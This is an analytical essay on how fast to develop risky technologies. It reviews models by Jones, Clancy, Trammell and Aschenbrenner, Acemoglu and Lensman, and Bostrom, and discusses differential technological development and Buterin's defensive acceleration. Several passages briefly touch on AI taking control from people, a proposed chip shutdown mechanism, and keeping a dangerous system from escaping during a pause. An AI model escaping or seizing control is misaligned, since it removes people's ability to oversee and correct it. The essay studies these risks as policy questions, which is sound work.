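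Giving more weight to the future can, oddly, raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If the technology affects only consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, much as Bostrom would expect. If the technology also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example, a fixed number of people are born each year, so a technology that doubles how long they live also doubles the number of people alive. Someone who adds up well-being without discounting would accept a 50% chance of extinction in return. But anyone who values a larger population could get one more safely by encouraging people to have more children.

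Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. As he says, many people think extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits than his.

His model is about how far to go with a dangerous technology. Speed hardly matters in it because he assumes that growth and risk arrive together, so a society that reached the stopping point in half the time would run the same total risk.

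### An extra year of science or a later danger

Clancy studies a single danger: that terrorists or other small groups will use advances in biology to design deadly viruses. He assumes that in the near future science makes this much easier and the yearly risk jumps, beginning a period he calls the "time of perils". Speeding up science brings both its benefits and the time of perils sooner, while pausing it for a year delays both by a year.

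He finds that if extinction is impossible, faster science is worth it as long as the new dangers raise the annual death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. With today's population, that would be 12 million extra deaths a year, an increase of about a fifth.

The forecasts he uses are well below this. The tournament's specialists put the rate of engineered pandemics at 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, the average pandemic would have to kill about 43% of all people to add 0.15% to yearly mortality. At the superforecasters' rate of 0.06%, even pandemics that killed everyone would add only 0.06%. Smaller attacks would raise both figures, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

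The tournament was more careful than an ordinary survey. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them with others of the same type, debated them with the other type, and could revise them at each stage. Many spent dozens of hours on it. These are the final median forecasts of the chance that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years:

| Pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
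|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The specialists' figures for engineered pathogens imply a yearly risk of about 0.05% after 2050, far lower than before, and the superforecasters' figures imply almost the same risk for that period. So the two groups disagree much more about the next few decades than about the rest of the century. These figures are weak evidence, because the median answers for different dates may come from different people and forecasts for 2100 are probably rough. But they fit the idea that the time of perils will end, which Clancy treats as a possible reason to speed up science and get through it sooner.

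The risk of extinction makes the case for faster science much weaker. By Clancy's estimates, the specialists' forecasts imply 20 times as much yearly mortality as the superforecasters', and 140 times as much risk of extinction. In one version of his model, someone who trusts the specialists should not want to accelerate science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. If the expected harm is proportional to the risk, the threshold for someone who trusts the superforecasters would be at least 14,000 years, though Bostrom would value the future far more highly than that.

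The discount rate therefore matters a great deal. If well-being stays constant, the whole future is worth 50 years of present well-being at a discount rate of 2%, 100 years at 1%, and 200 years at 0.5%. Even a person who believes the specialists should favour faster science at 2%, but should oppose it at 0.5%. A critic can object that the conclusion then depends on caring less about later people, a kind of discounting Ord rejects.

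Supporters of discounting can reply that the future is uncertain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, as quoted by 2PM, call it "uncontroversial to discount later periods for reasons of uncertainty". Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that today's science policy stops affecting anyone's life. The benefits of speeding up science now should then count for less the later they come.

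This reply works for the benefits of science but not for extinction. If the world changes completely in 2060, a slightly faster rate of discovery in the 2020s may not matter to the people living then. But if everyone died in 2050, nobody would be alive in 2060. Someone who discounts for this reason should apply the 2% to the benefits of science and a much lower rate to the loss from extinction, which makes acceleration look worse than it does with a single rate.

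Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, whose forecasts imply that faster science is good unless the long-run future is worth an enormous amount. Superforecasters have a good record on short-term questions, and specialists may worry too much about their own subject, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of it. But that record is weak evidence of how well superforecasters can predict extinction. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030, and no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

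### Whether safety speeds up too

The three models differ most in how faster progress affects safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a government that spends more on safety as people get richer. If it expects faster growth, it spends more even before people get richer, because there is more to lose. Jones leaves safety work out. In Clancy's main calculation, faster science brings the danger sooner but does not reduce it, though he also considers the possibility that better science would reduce it.

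Clancy's report begins with a case where acceleration would be especially harmful. In it, academic science produces the knowledge needed to make deadly viruses, while the best defences come from artificial intelligence, which companies develop at a pace that university grants don't affect. In the earlier example, with the dangerous technique due in year 10 and the defence in year 15, speeding up academic science by a year would bring the technique forward to year 9 but leave the defence in year 15, so people would be exposed for six years instead of five.

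There is some evidence that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. Clancy mentions that health has taken a growing share of both spending and research, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, or at least their own country. Protection against extinction benefits everyone alive and everyone who might live later, so each country has a reason to leave it to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, which is about a millionth of world income. They think the true figure is much higher, because rules that hold back dangerous products also cost money and because work against smaller disasters also reduces existential risk. They also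 cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

Competition may make this worse. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft, models rival developers and finds that they eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, much as the government does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Until then, they may spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. The outcome is better when the rivals trust one another, or when one is far enough ahead to be careful and still win.

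If faster growth doesn't lead governments to buy enough safety, it may still help, because better sensors and vaccines come partly from general science. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main reason for expecting the danger to shrink would no longer hold. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

Jones says it may be best to delay a dangerous technology while people are still finding ways to make it safer, and he cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that supports delay when the damage would be hard to undo. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to his model. According to a correction posted in August 2025, the best choice for some parameter values is to pause before going on.

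Direct safety work helps in all these models, whatever they imply about speed. In Jones's formula with log utility and 10% growth, cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 1% turns a technology that society should abandon at once into one worth using for forty years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models what might happen if artificial intelligence took control from people, concludes that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety research.

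## Speeding up protective technologies before the danger arrives

Supporters of differential technological development want people to do safety work before a danger arrives. They believe that some technologies protect people from the dangers of others, that people can often tell in advance which ones will do so, and that funders and governments can get those ready first. Critics mostly dispute that people can identify protective technologies in advance.

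### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom named the idea in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen reprints in full. He argued that if a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban. A single violation could be fatal if the technology is something like a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. Bostrom thought people had more control over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He wanted defences against such machines in place before many independent groups can build them, because a technology that many people have is very hard to contain.

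He treated work that helps attackers and defenders equally as neutral, unless it comes from "countries we identify as responsible". He considered such work from those countries useful because it widens their lead over their enemies. Most governments consider themselves responsible, so this exception could justify almost any weapons programme.

In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom restated the idea as a general principle and added technologies that protect against natural dangers, such as asteroids. He also warned about "technology coupling", where work on one technology predictably leads to another. His example was emulating human brains on computers, which some people saw as a safer route to intelligent machines. Half-finished work on it might first let engineers build brain-like machines that nobody understood. A funder therefore has to consider both what a protective technology would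 do and what other technologies it would make easier to build.

Bostrom repeated the principle in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing whether one of them will destroy whoever draws it. Sandberg uses the paper's example of nuclear weapons. They need rare materials and expensive factories, but nobody knew that beforehand. If people could have set off a nuclear explosion with household ingredients, civilisation might have ended soon after the method became widely known. No defensive technology would have been much use against that, and the paper also considers far stronger policing and global government.

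### Why order matters if everything arrives eventually

The technology completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research stops, which seems to make the order of invention unimportant. Sandberg points out that this can't be true of every possible machine, because there are far too many combinations of parts to build, so the relevant test is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any important capability that somebody wanted. His examples are Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine with an airscrew, which preceded the helicopter by centuries, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, designed in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. These examples support the conjecture only weakly, because people remember old ideas that worked and forget those that nobody ever built.

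Even if the conjecture is true, the order of inventions affects how long people go without protection, as in the earlier pathogen example. It may also determine whether research continues at all, since research would end if a weapon killed everyone before the defence arrived.

Early technologies also influence later ones. Sandberg says the first to arrive tends to attract investment, set technical standards, and shape public attitudes and the law, which can make it hard for a safer rival to catch up. He imagines a world in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons, so that settlements on other planets might have survived a nuclear war. But the settlers would have had to live without supplies from Earth, and the rockets could have carried warheads as soon as somebody invented them.

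### Safety technologies, defences and substitutes

Sandbrink and his co-authors summarise their 2022 working paper in *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*. They count a technology as risk-increasing if it does "insidious harm" or could cause a catastrophe. The table compares the safety technologies, defences and substitutes that can reduce such risks.

| Type | How it reduces the risk | Example | Possible weakness |
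|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology | Locks that prevent anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon | Users may resist it |
| Defensive technology | Limits the damage without changing the risky technology | Vaccines | Attackers may find a way round it |
| Substitute | Does a similar job with less risk | Refrigerants that do not damage the ozone layer | It may bring a new danger |

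The nuclear locks show why timing matters even when the protection is part of the weapon itself. The United States introduced them in the 1960s, when it already had thousands of weapons. Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented the locks and adopted them slowly, and that somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Security engineers therefore advise building protection in from the start.

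Substitutes can work for weapons as well as for civilian technologies. *Beyond defensive technology* mentions landmines that deactivate or biodegrade after a time. Such mines would still kill soldiers during a war but wouldn't endanger civilians decades later. The paper finds little writing on this kind of substitute.

In their working paper, Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as one way to generate options, which governments should then judge more broadly. The approach depends on foresight and control over timing, and both can be difficult.

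Predictions about what a technology will do have sometimes been very wrong. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet military censors saw no use for Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers drew on it when they designed stealth bombers.

Sandberg thinks dangers are easier to predict when they come from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be extremely destructive before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Dangers are also easier to predict when a technology improves in small steps, or spreads slowly enough for people to see the harm and respond, as they did with cars.

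Changing when a technology arrives can be expensive. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought a technology forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. In the more ordinary case of solar panels, the price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in shipments cuts the price by almost 90%. Early support can have a large effect, but it may take decades.

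Encryption that resists quantum computers is one of the clearest examples of the approach. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today, and researchers knew this long before anyone could build one. The defence acts directly on the problem and improves on something that already exists, both of which Sandberg considers good signs for a technological solution. It also has to be in use early, because spies can record messages now and decrypt them later. If a message sent today must stay secret for 20 years and the computer arrives in 15, the sender already needs the new encryption.

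### Defensive acceleration

Bostrom's principle leaves open who should control the protective technologies. Vitalik Buterin gives an answer in *d/acc* (2025), written a year after the essay that introduced the term. He wants to speed up technologies that shift the offence-defence balance towards defence, but only those that don't give more power to central authorities. He thinks these aims support each other, because small free societies can survive where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. When defence is hard, people tend to fight until the strongest rules everyone.

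Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sensors detect the virus early, people carry devices that test the air for it, and buildings already filter their air. Medical facilities everywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions within weeks. About 60% of people wear masks when their devices detect the virus and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away.

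The story is plausible partly because the effects of partial measures multiply. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and filtering halves that to 1.25. If 60% of people then take precautions that halve how much they spread the virus, the average falls by another 30%, to about 0.9. An outbreak shrinks when the average is below 1, so neither measure has to be perfect and nobody has to force the other 40% to comply.

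Buterin defends the combination by considering what would happen if either part were missing. If people accelerated decentralised technologies without favouring defence, perhaps no single group would control everyone, but attacks would remain easy. The world would be in constant danger of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent power by promising protection.

People who favoured defence but didn't care about decentralisation might accept extreme central control. Buterin quotes a scenario from Bostrom's 2019 paper in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that records them continuously. He objects that the central authority is often a source of danger itself. As examples, he says that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, though scientists still dispute this, and that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

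If people pursued decentralised defence without acceleration, they would lose the benefits of growth, and anyone who secretly kept advancing would get ahead. Buterin accepts that restraint has sometimes worked, as with the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

His comparison shows what people lose by giving up each aim, but not that they can always have all of them. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences works badly if one supplier refuses, so it may need a central authority that can compel every supplier. Publishing the details of a defence lets people check it and make it locally, but it also lets attackers study it. Buterin thinks the best objection to his first essay is that defences may need more time than people have, and that only slowing the danger could provide that time.

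### Why markets may choose another order

Markets sometimes produce safety very well. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet aircraft, and Nielsen says three crashed in its first year. Customers could see the danger, the Comet never really recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Nielsen calls this a "safety loop". The loop works poorly when the harm falls on people other than the customers, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure.

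Daron Acemoglu argues in "Distorted Innovation" (2023) that firms choose research by the profit they expect, so they do too much of it where profit margins are high and too little where most of the benefit goes to other people. He estimates that the resulting losses could be large in industrial automation, health care and energy, though he calls the evidence suggestive.

In a made-up example, a firm can develop a dangerous product that would earn it $10 million and cause others $15 million of harm, or a protective one that would earn it $8 million and bring others $20 million of benefit. It chooses the dangerous product, although society would be $33 million better off with the protective one. Before the firm invests in either, a subsidy of just over $2 million would change its choice. Once it has trained its engineers and built its factories, the dangerous product might earn $13 million,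 and the subsidy would have to exceed $5 million. Redirecting the firm is cheaper early on, which supports acting before the danger arrives.

Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies underinvest in cancer drugs that need long trials. The patent usually starts running before the trials do, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Drugs that prevent cancer, or treat it early, take longest to test because researchers must wait to see who falls ill or dies. Companies have even less reason to develop a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, because it may never have any customers.

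Governments can try to correct this with taxes on dangerous products, subsidies for protective ones, or legal liability. Buterin suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an artificial intelligence takes over the equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give many people a reason to secure what they own. He warns that too much liability would drive out small inventors. Liability also can't fully deter the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, whether it does $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

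Buterin concludes that protective work needs public money or donations, especially if no one is meant to control it. Firms find it harder to profit from a vaccine or device that anyone may copy, and he notes that the leading projects in most of the fields he wants to speed up are proprietary.

### Whether people can sort technologies

Once people agree to pay for protective technologies, they have to decide which technologies are protective. Nielsen often hears some well-informed people call a technology "obviously" defensive while others call the same one "obviously" offensive, and he works through several examples.

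A second-strike weapon, such as a missile on a hidden submarine, lets a country retaliate after a nuclear attack. It could kill millions of people, but its purpose is to deter other countries from attacking. Whether it makes the world safer depends on the country's military doctrine, its institutions, its relations with its rivals and how easily the country could use the weapon to strike first.

Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield raises the opposite problem. Many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, even though it was meant to destroy incoming missiles. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, and one builds a shield that stops 90% of them. If its enemy attacks first, 100 missiles get through, which is a catastrophe. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of its enemy's missiles on the ground, only 100 are left to fire back, and ten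 get through. The shield is therefore most useful to a country that starts the war. Its enemy can work this out too, and may attack before the shield is finished.

Vaccines are a much easier case, but a government could protect its own soldiers with a vaccine and then release the disease, or deny the vaccine to a group it wanted to harm. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are protective overall.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, divides people more evenly. Some see it as protection against global warming. In 2019, Bostrom warned against forms of it that would let individuals change the whole climate on their own. Nielsen also cites the climate scientist Alan Robock, who notes that adding particles to the upper atmosphere might disrupt the Indian monsoon and so the food supply of a large population.

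*Beyond defensive technology* also distinguishes defensive technologies from those that preserve the existing balance of power. A disruptive invention can help either the stronger or the weaker side, and can make attacks either more or less profitable. Someone who wants stability and someone who wants to protect a weak country from a strong one may therefore classify the same invention differently.

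Bostrom's 2002 list of the technologies most worth promoting includes superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any person. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could then help with other dangers. For example, it might shorten the time between the invention of self-copying machines and a defence against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would put it on the list, and that such lists may partly reflect what people happen to be worried about. But he is coming to think that using superintelligence for protective work may be essential.

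Nick Beckstead tried to settle the question with numbers in *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* (2015), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He used a 2008 survey of people at a conference on catastrophic risks, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. Artificial intelligence accounted for 5 percentage points of this, leaving 14 for everything else, or about 0.16 points a year if the risk was spread evenly from 2015. Beckstead assumed that advanced artificial intelligence, if developed safely, would remove all the other risks. Getting it a year sooner would therefore avoid about 0.16 points of other risk but leave one year less to prepare.

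Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much each year of preparation reduces the risk. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the 5-point risk, each lost year adds 0.125 points on average, so speeding up reduces total risk. If ten years would be enough to halve it, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and speeding up increases total risk. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and Beckstead had little confidence in the survey. The same reasoning could therefore support either speeding up superintelligence or slowing it down.

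### When attackers and defenders both improve

A correct judgement about a technology can become wrong as more people use it. In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of invasions and of attacks on software. In these models, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

When two small armies face each other across a long border, the defender can't guard all of it. Enlarging both armies at first makes it easier for the attacker to push through a gap, but when both are very large, the defender leaves no gaps.

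Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them separately with equal success. The defenders fix every flaw they find, but an attacker needs to find only one that they missed.

| Share of the flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a flaw to use |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

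A tool that makes both sides equally better at finding flaws is dangerous in the upper half of this table and protective in the lower half. So Bostrom was wrong to assume that work that helps both sides equally must be neutral. Anyone funding such a tool needs to know roughly how good each side is at finding flaws now and how much the tool will improve them.

The result also depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws but defenders fix only half of theirs, attackers still have about 50 to use. Biological defence may not follow the same pattern, because a program has a limited number of flaws, while there is no short list of possible viruses for defenders to work through. They may do better with protection that works against many viruses at once.

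### Who decides and how they correct mistakes

These judgements are difficult, so it matters who makes them. Nielsen points out that supporters of differential technological development assume the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who understand and control technology. In this respect, they resemble people who want almost unlimited progress. Someone who would rather live with less technology has little influence over either group.

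Sandberg sees an advantage in having many independent funders. Suppose ten funders each consider a protective project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that all ten reject it is about one in ten million. But if a dangerous project looks protective and each funder has a 20% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 89%. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing what they know before they decide, although they may then all make the same mistake.

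Buterin has tried to design ways for large groups to choose what to fund. One method, quadratic funding, adds more money to projects with many small donors than to those with a few large ones, but critics found that it became a popularity contest. In his newer method, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some result. Competing computer models estimate the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and each model is weighted using the jurors' answers. He prefers narrow questions because people answer broad ones badly. In one experiment, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. But a juror who can say which of two projects was more useful may not know whether either could help someone make a weapon.

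The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with artificial intelligence. Acting too early may commit them to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Nielsen is tempted by a just-in-time approach for similar reasons, but he also suggests that independent evaluators from different backgrounds should regularly reconsider whether each line of work is still protective.

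The history of refrigerators is a good argument for regularly reviewing protective technologies. Manufacturers replaced ammonia, which is poisonous, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much safer for the people in the room. But in the 1970s, scientists found that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Similarly, asbestos protected buildings from fire but gave cancer to many of the people who worked with it. The damage to the ozone layer would have been hard to predict, but regular reviews might have led to a faster response once there was evidence.

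Supporters can also judge particular applications instead of whole fields, which avoids many of the disputes about sorting. For example, a funder of geoengineering research can pay for computer models of the monsoon without paying for devices that spray particles. Nielsen thinks the effects of a brain-computer interface, which connects a person's brain to a machine, will depend on who owns it, how secure it is and whether a company or government could use it to influence people. A funder could therefore support secure designs that the user controls without supporting the whole field.

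Funders can also start with the clearest cases, such as clean indoor air. Filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet, and they help with ordinary colds and flu in the meantime. The worry about the missile shield, that a protected country is freer to attack, is weaker here because a country that released a virus would still be exposed outdoors and through close contact. The worry also shrinks as more countries install the same protection. Sandberg finds that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad but less about what would make it safer.

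### Funding and results so far

Buterin has paid for some of this work himself. His fund Balvi supports research on vaccines, air quality and the early detection of epidemics, and requires the results to be open source. In January 2026 he said he had set aside 16,384 ether, worth over $40 million at the time, for secure and open hardware and software in several fields, including biotechnology. A year earlier, he had listed signs of progress in *d/acc*, including open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air and a full day of talks at a conference in late 2024, but these show activity and don't measure how much safer anyone has become.

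Such measurements are hard to make because nobody can observe a fall in the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Researchers can measure only whether a defence does its immediate job.

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. In the final round, the competitors' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. This is good evidence that defenders can automate much of the work. But an attacker could use just the part of such a system that finds flaws, so the effect on security depends on how quickly defenders adopt it.

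The results for indoor air are more modest. A randomised trial published in 2025 tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The rate of respiratory infection, the trial's main measure, was about 9% lower with the lamps, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A secondary analysis of weekly infections found a fall of about 12%, which was less likely to be due to chance. The lamps didn't cover bedrooms, where residents also catch infections, so better coverage might achieve more. But stopping a virus that spreads from each person to 2.5 others would require a 60% cut in transmission. If lamps achieved only 12%, other defences would have to provide most of that cut.

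## Whether dangerous technologies must also be slowed

A dangerous technology may arrive before the defences against it are ready. In *d/acc*, Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his original essay came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that his defences would be worth building if the world had half a century before very powerful AI. But they thought machines as capable as people might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. They argued that with so little time, people would have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up the defences.

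### Speeding up the defence and delaying the danger

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a dangerous technology is six years away and the defence against it needs 30 years of work at today's pace.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | year 6 | year 30 | 24 |
| Work on the defence twice as fast | year 6 | year 15 | 9 |
| Delay the danger by five years | year 11 | year 30 | 19 |
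| Do both | year 11 | year 15 | 4 |

Doubling the pace helps much more than the delay does, but each further doubling helps less. The first doubling saves 15 years, the second 7.5 and the third less than 4. To have the defence ready by year 6, people would have to work five times as fast as they do now. If they could delay the danger by nine years, working twice as fast would be enough.

The table assumes that work on the defence continues during the delay, which may be impossible if the same research produces both the danger and the defence.

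In some fields an adequate defence may never arrive. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defensive acceleration can work, because some emerging technologies seem much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against, and they give biological weapons as an example. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and they think a halt might have to last for decades.

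Their claim about biology is based on judgement rather than measurement, and there is reason to doubt it, because some protections, such as clean indoor air, work against many viruses. But a society that relies only on defences needs a good defence against every weapon that could destroy it.

### Buterin's stopgaps

Buterin would start with legal liability for the harm AI causes. He would put much of it on users, because they decide what to do with the technology, and some on the companies that develop and supply it, because most users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He prefers liability to detailed rules because they go out of date quickly. For example, a bill proposed in California applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million.

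If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would stop working unless they received digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one company's or army's chips running without keeping all of them running. Governments would use this power only after signs that AI was starting to do something catastrophic, but they would have to get these chips into data centres years earlier.

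Buterin suggests, without giving evidence, that a year of wartime effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. If so, a one-year shutdown would be more than enough to finish the defence that takes 30 years in the example. He regards both liability and the shutdown as temporary measures, because he estimates that anything people can do on a supercomputer now will probably be possible on a laptop in about five years.

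### Why gradual adoption can be best

Governments can also slow the use of a technology without slowing its development. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

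A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output per year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of the disaster if the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss if stuck covers all later years and includes the damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

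Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, and the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear if it is coming. After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Sectors where the damage would be smallest should adopt first. With an old technology that improves by 2% a year, the formula gives these results:

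| Years without a disaster | Share of sectors that should have adopted, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first few decades, society should adopt the faster-improving technology more slowly, for two reasons. A more powerful technology does more damage in the sectors that can't stop using it. Waiting also sacrifices little value, because the example uses a discount rate of 4% a year, so output that grows by 3.8% a year is worth almost as much today if it comes decades later.

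These results depend heavily on the assumption that some sectors will be unable to switch back. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and all of them should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The example also assumes that the yearly damage is one to five times the sector's output. If the damage is smaller than the output, gradual adoption can still be best, but a faster-improving technology should then spread faster.

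The model probably understates what is lost by waiting, because in it the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Real firms pay for improvements partly out of sales, so slow adoption would delay the improvements. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

Unregulated firms in the model adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. More dangerous sectors may also adopt it before safer ones. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be a disaster for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people have more reason to think it is safe, and letting the other sectors choose freely. Regulators would need to know roughly which uses could do the most harm, but not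 which inventions will matter.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that society learns about harms just by waiting. If people discover a technology's harms only by using it, they learn nothing by delaying it. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year and has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 30 a year. Using it for one year loses 2 on average (10 − 0.4 × 30). But if that year shows whether it is harmful, society can drop a harmful technology and keep a safe one. The second year is then worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10), so trying the technology gains 4 over the two years. If society can't drop it, the second year also loses 2 on average, and trying it loses 4 over the two years.

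Trying a technology out in the real world makes sense when people can reverse the decision and can't learn as much in a laboratory. It makes much less sense for something like an engineered virus, because nobody can recall a virus after it has spread.

### What delay costs people alive now

Delaying a technology can mean that people die whom it would have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates this loss only for people alive today, whereas Bostrom's earlier *Astronomical Waste* counted everyone who might ever live and found that even a small gain in safety could justify an enormous delay. The new paper supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could end ageing and extend that to about 1,400. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone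 was below 97%.

Most people who want to slow AI don't want to give it up forever, so the part of the paper about timing is more useful. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a one-in-forty chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a year of safety research would cut it to 18%. Waiting a year would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of one in forty, which only just makes up for the deaths during that year. The best delay is longer when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily, but in most of the cases he tries, the best delay is less than ten years.

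The one-in-forty figure overstates the harm of short delays. It fits an average of 40 remaining years of life, but only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because much of the world's population is fairly young. At that rate, waiting a year in the example saves more than three times as many lives as it loses, and it would make sense to wait several years.

Bostrom would rather pause late than early. He expects safety research to be most productive in the weeks and months after developers build a dangerous system, when researchers can test it. In many of the cases he considers, developers should therefore build the system quickly, then wait a few months or years before releasing it. During the wait, they must keep it from escaping and keep thieves and impatient governments from using it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

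In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so his objection doesn't depend on future generations. Bostrom says in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

### Rivals, enforcers and old bans

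Slowing down is also less useful if rivals continue. If the leading company stops for a year and its closest rival is three months behind, the technology arrives at most three months late. A longer delay requires an agreement that includes the rival, or some way of holding it back. Rivals that have been copying the leader may also slow down, but only until they learn to make progress on their own.

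Whoever enforces a slowdown also gains power over a valuable technology. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He thinks proposals to regulate leading AI companies ignore who will control the regulator. Because the largest companies can afford the most lawyers, he also expects them to write the rules and use those rules to keep competitors out.

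The chips Buterin proposes would need signatures from all three international bodies to keep running, so any one of the three could shut down most of the world's AI computing by refusing to sign. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

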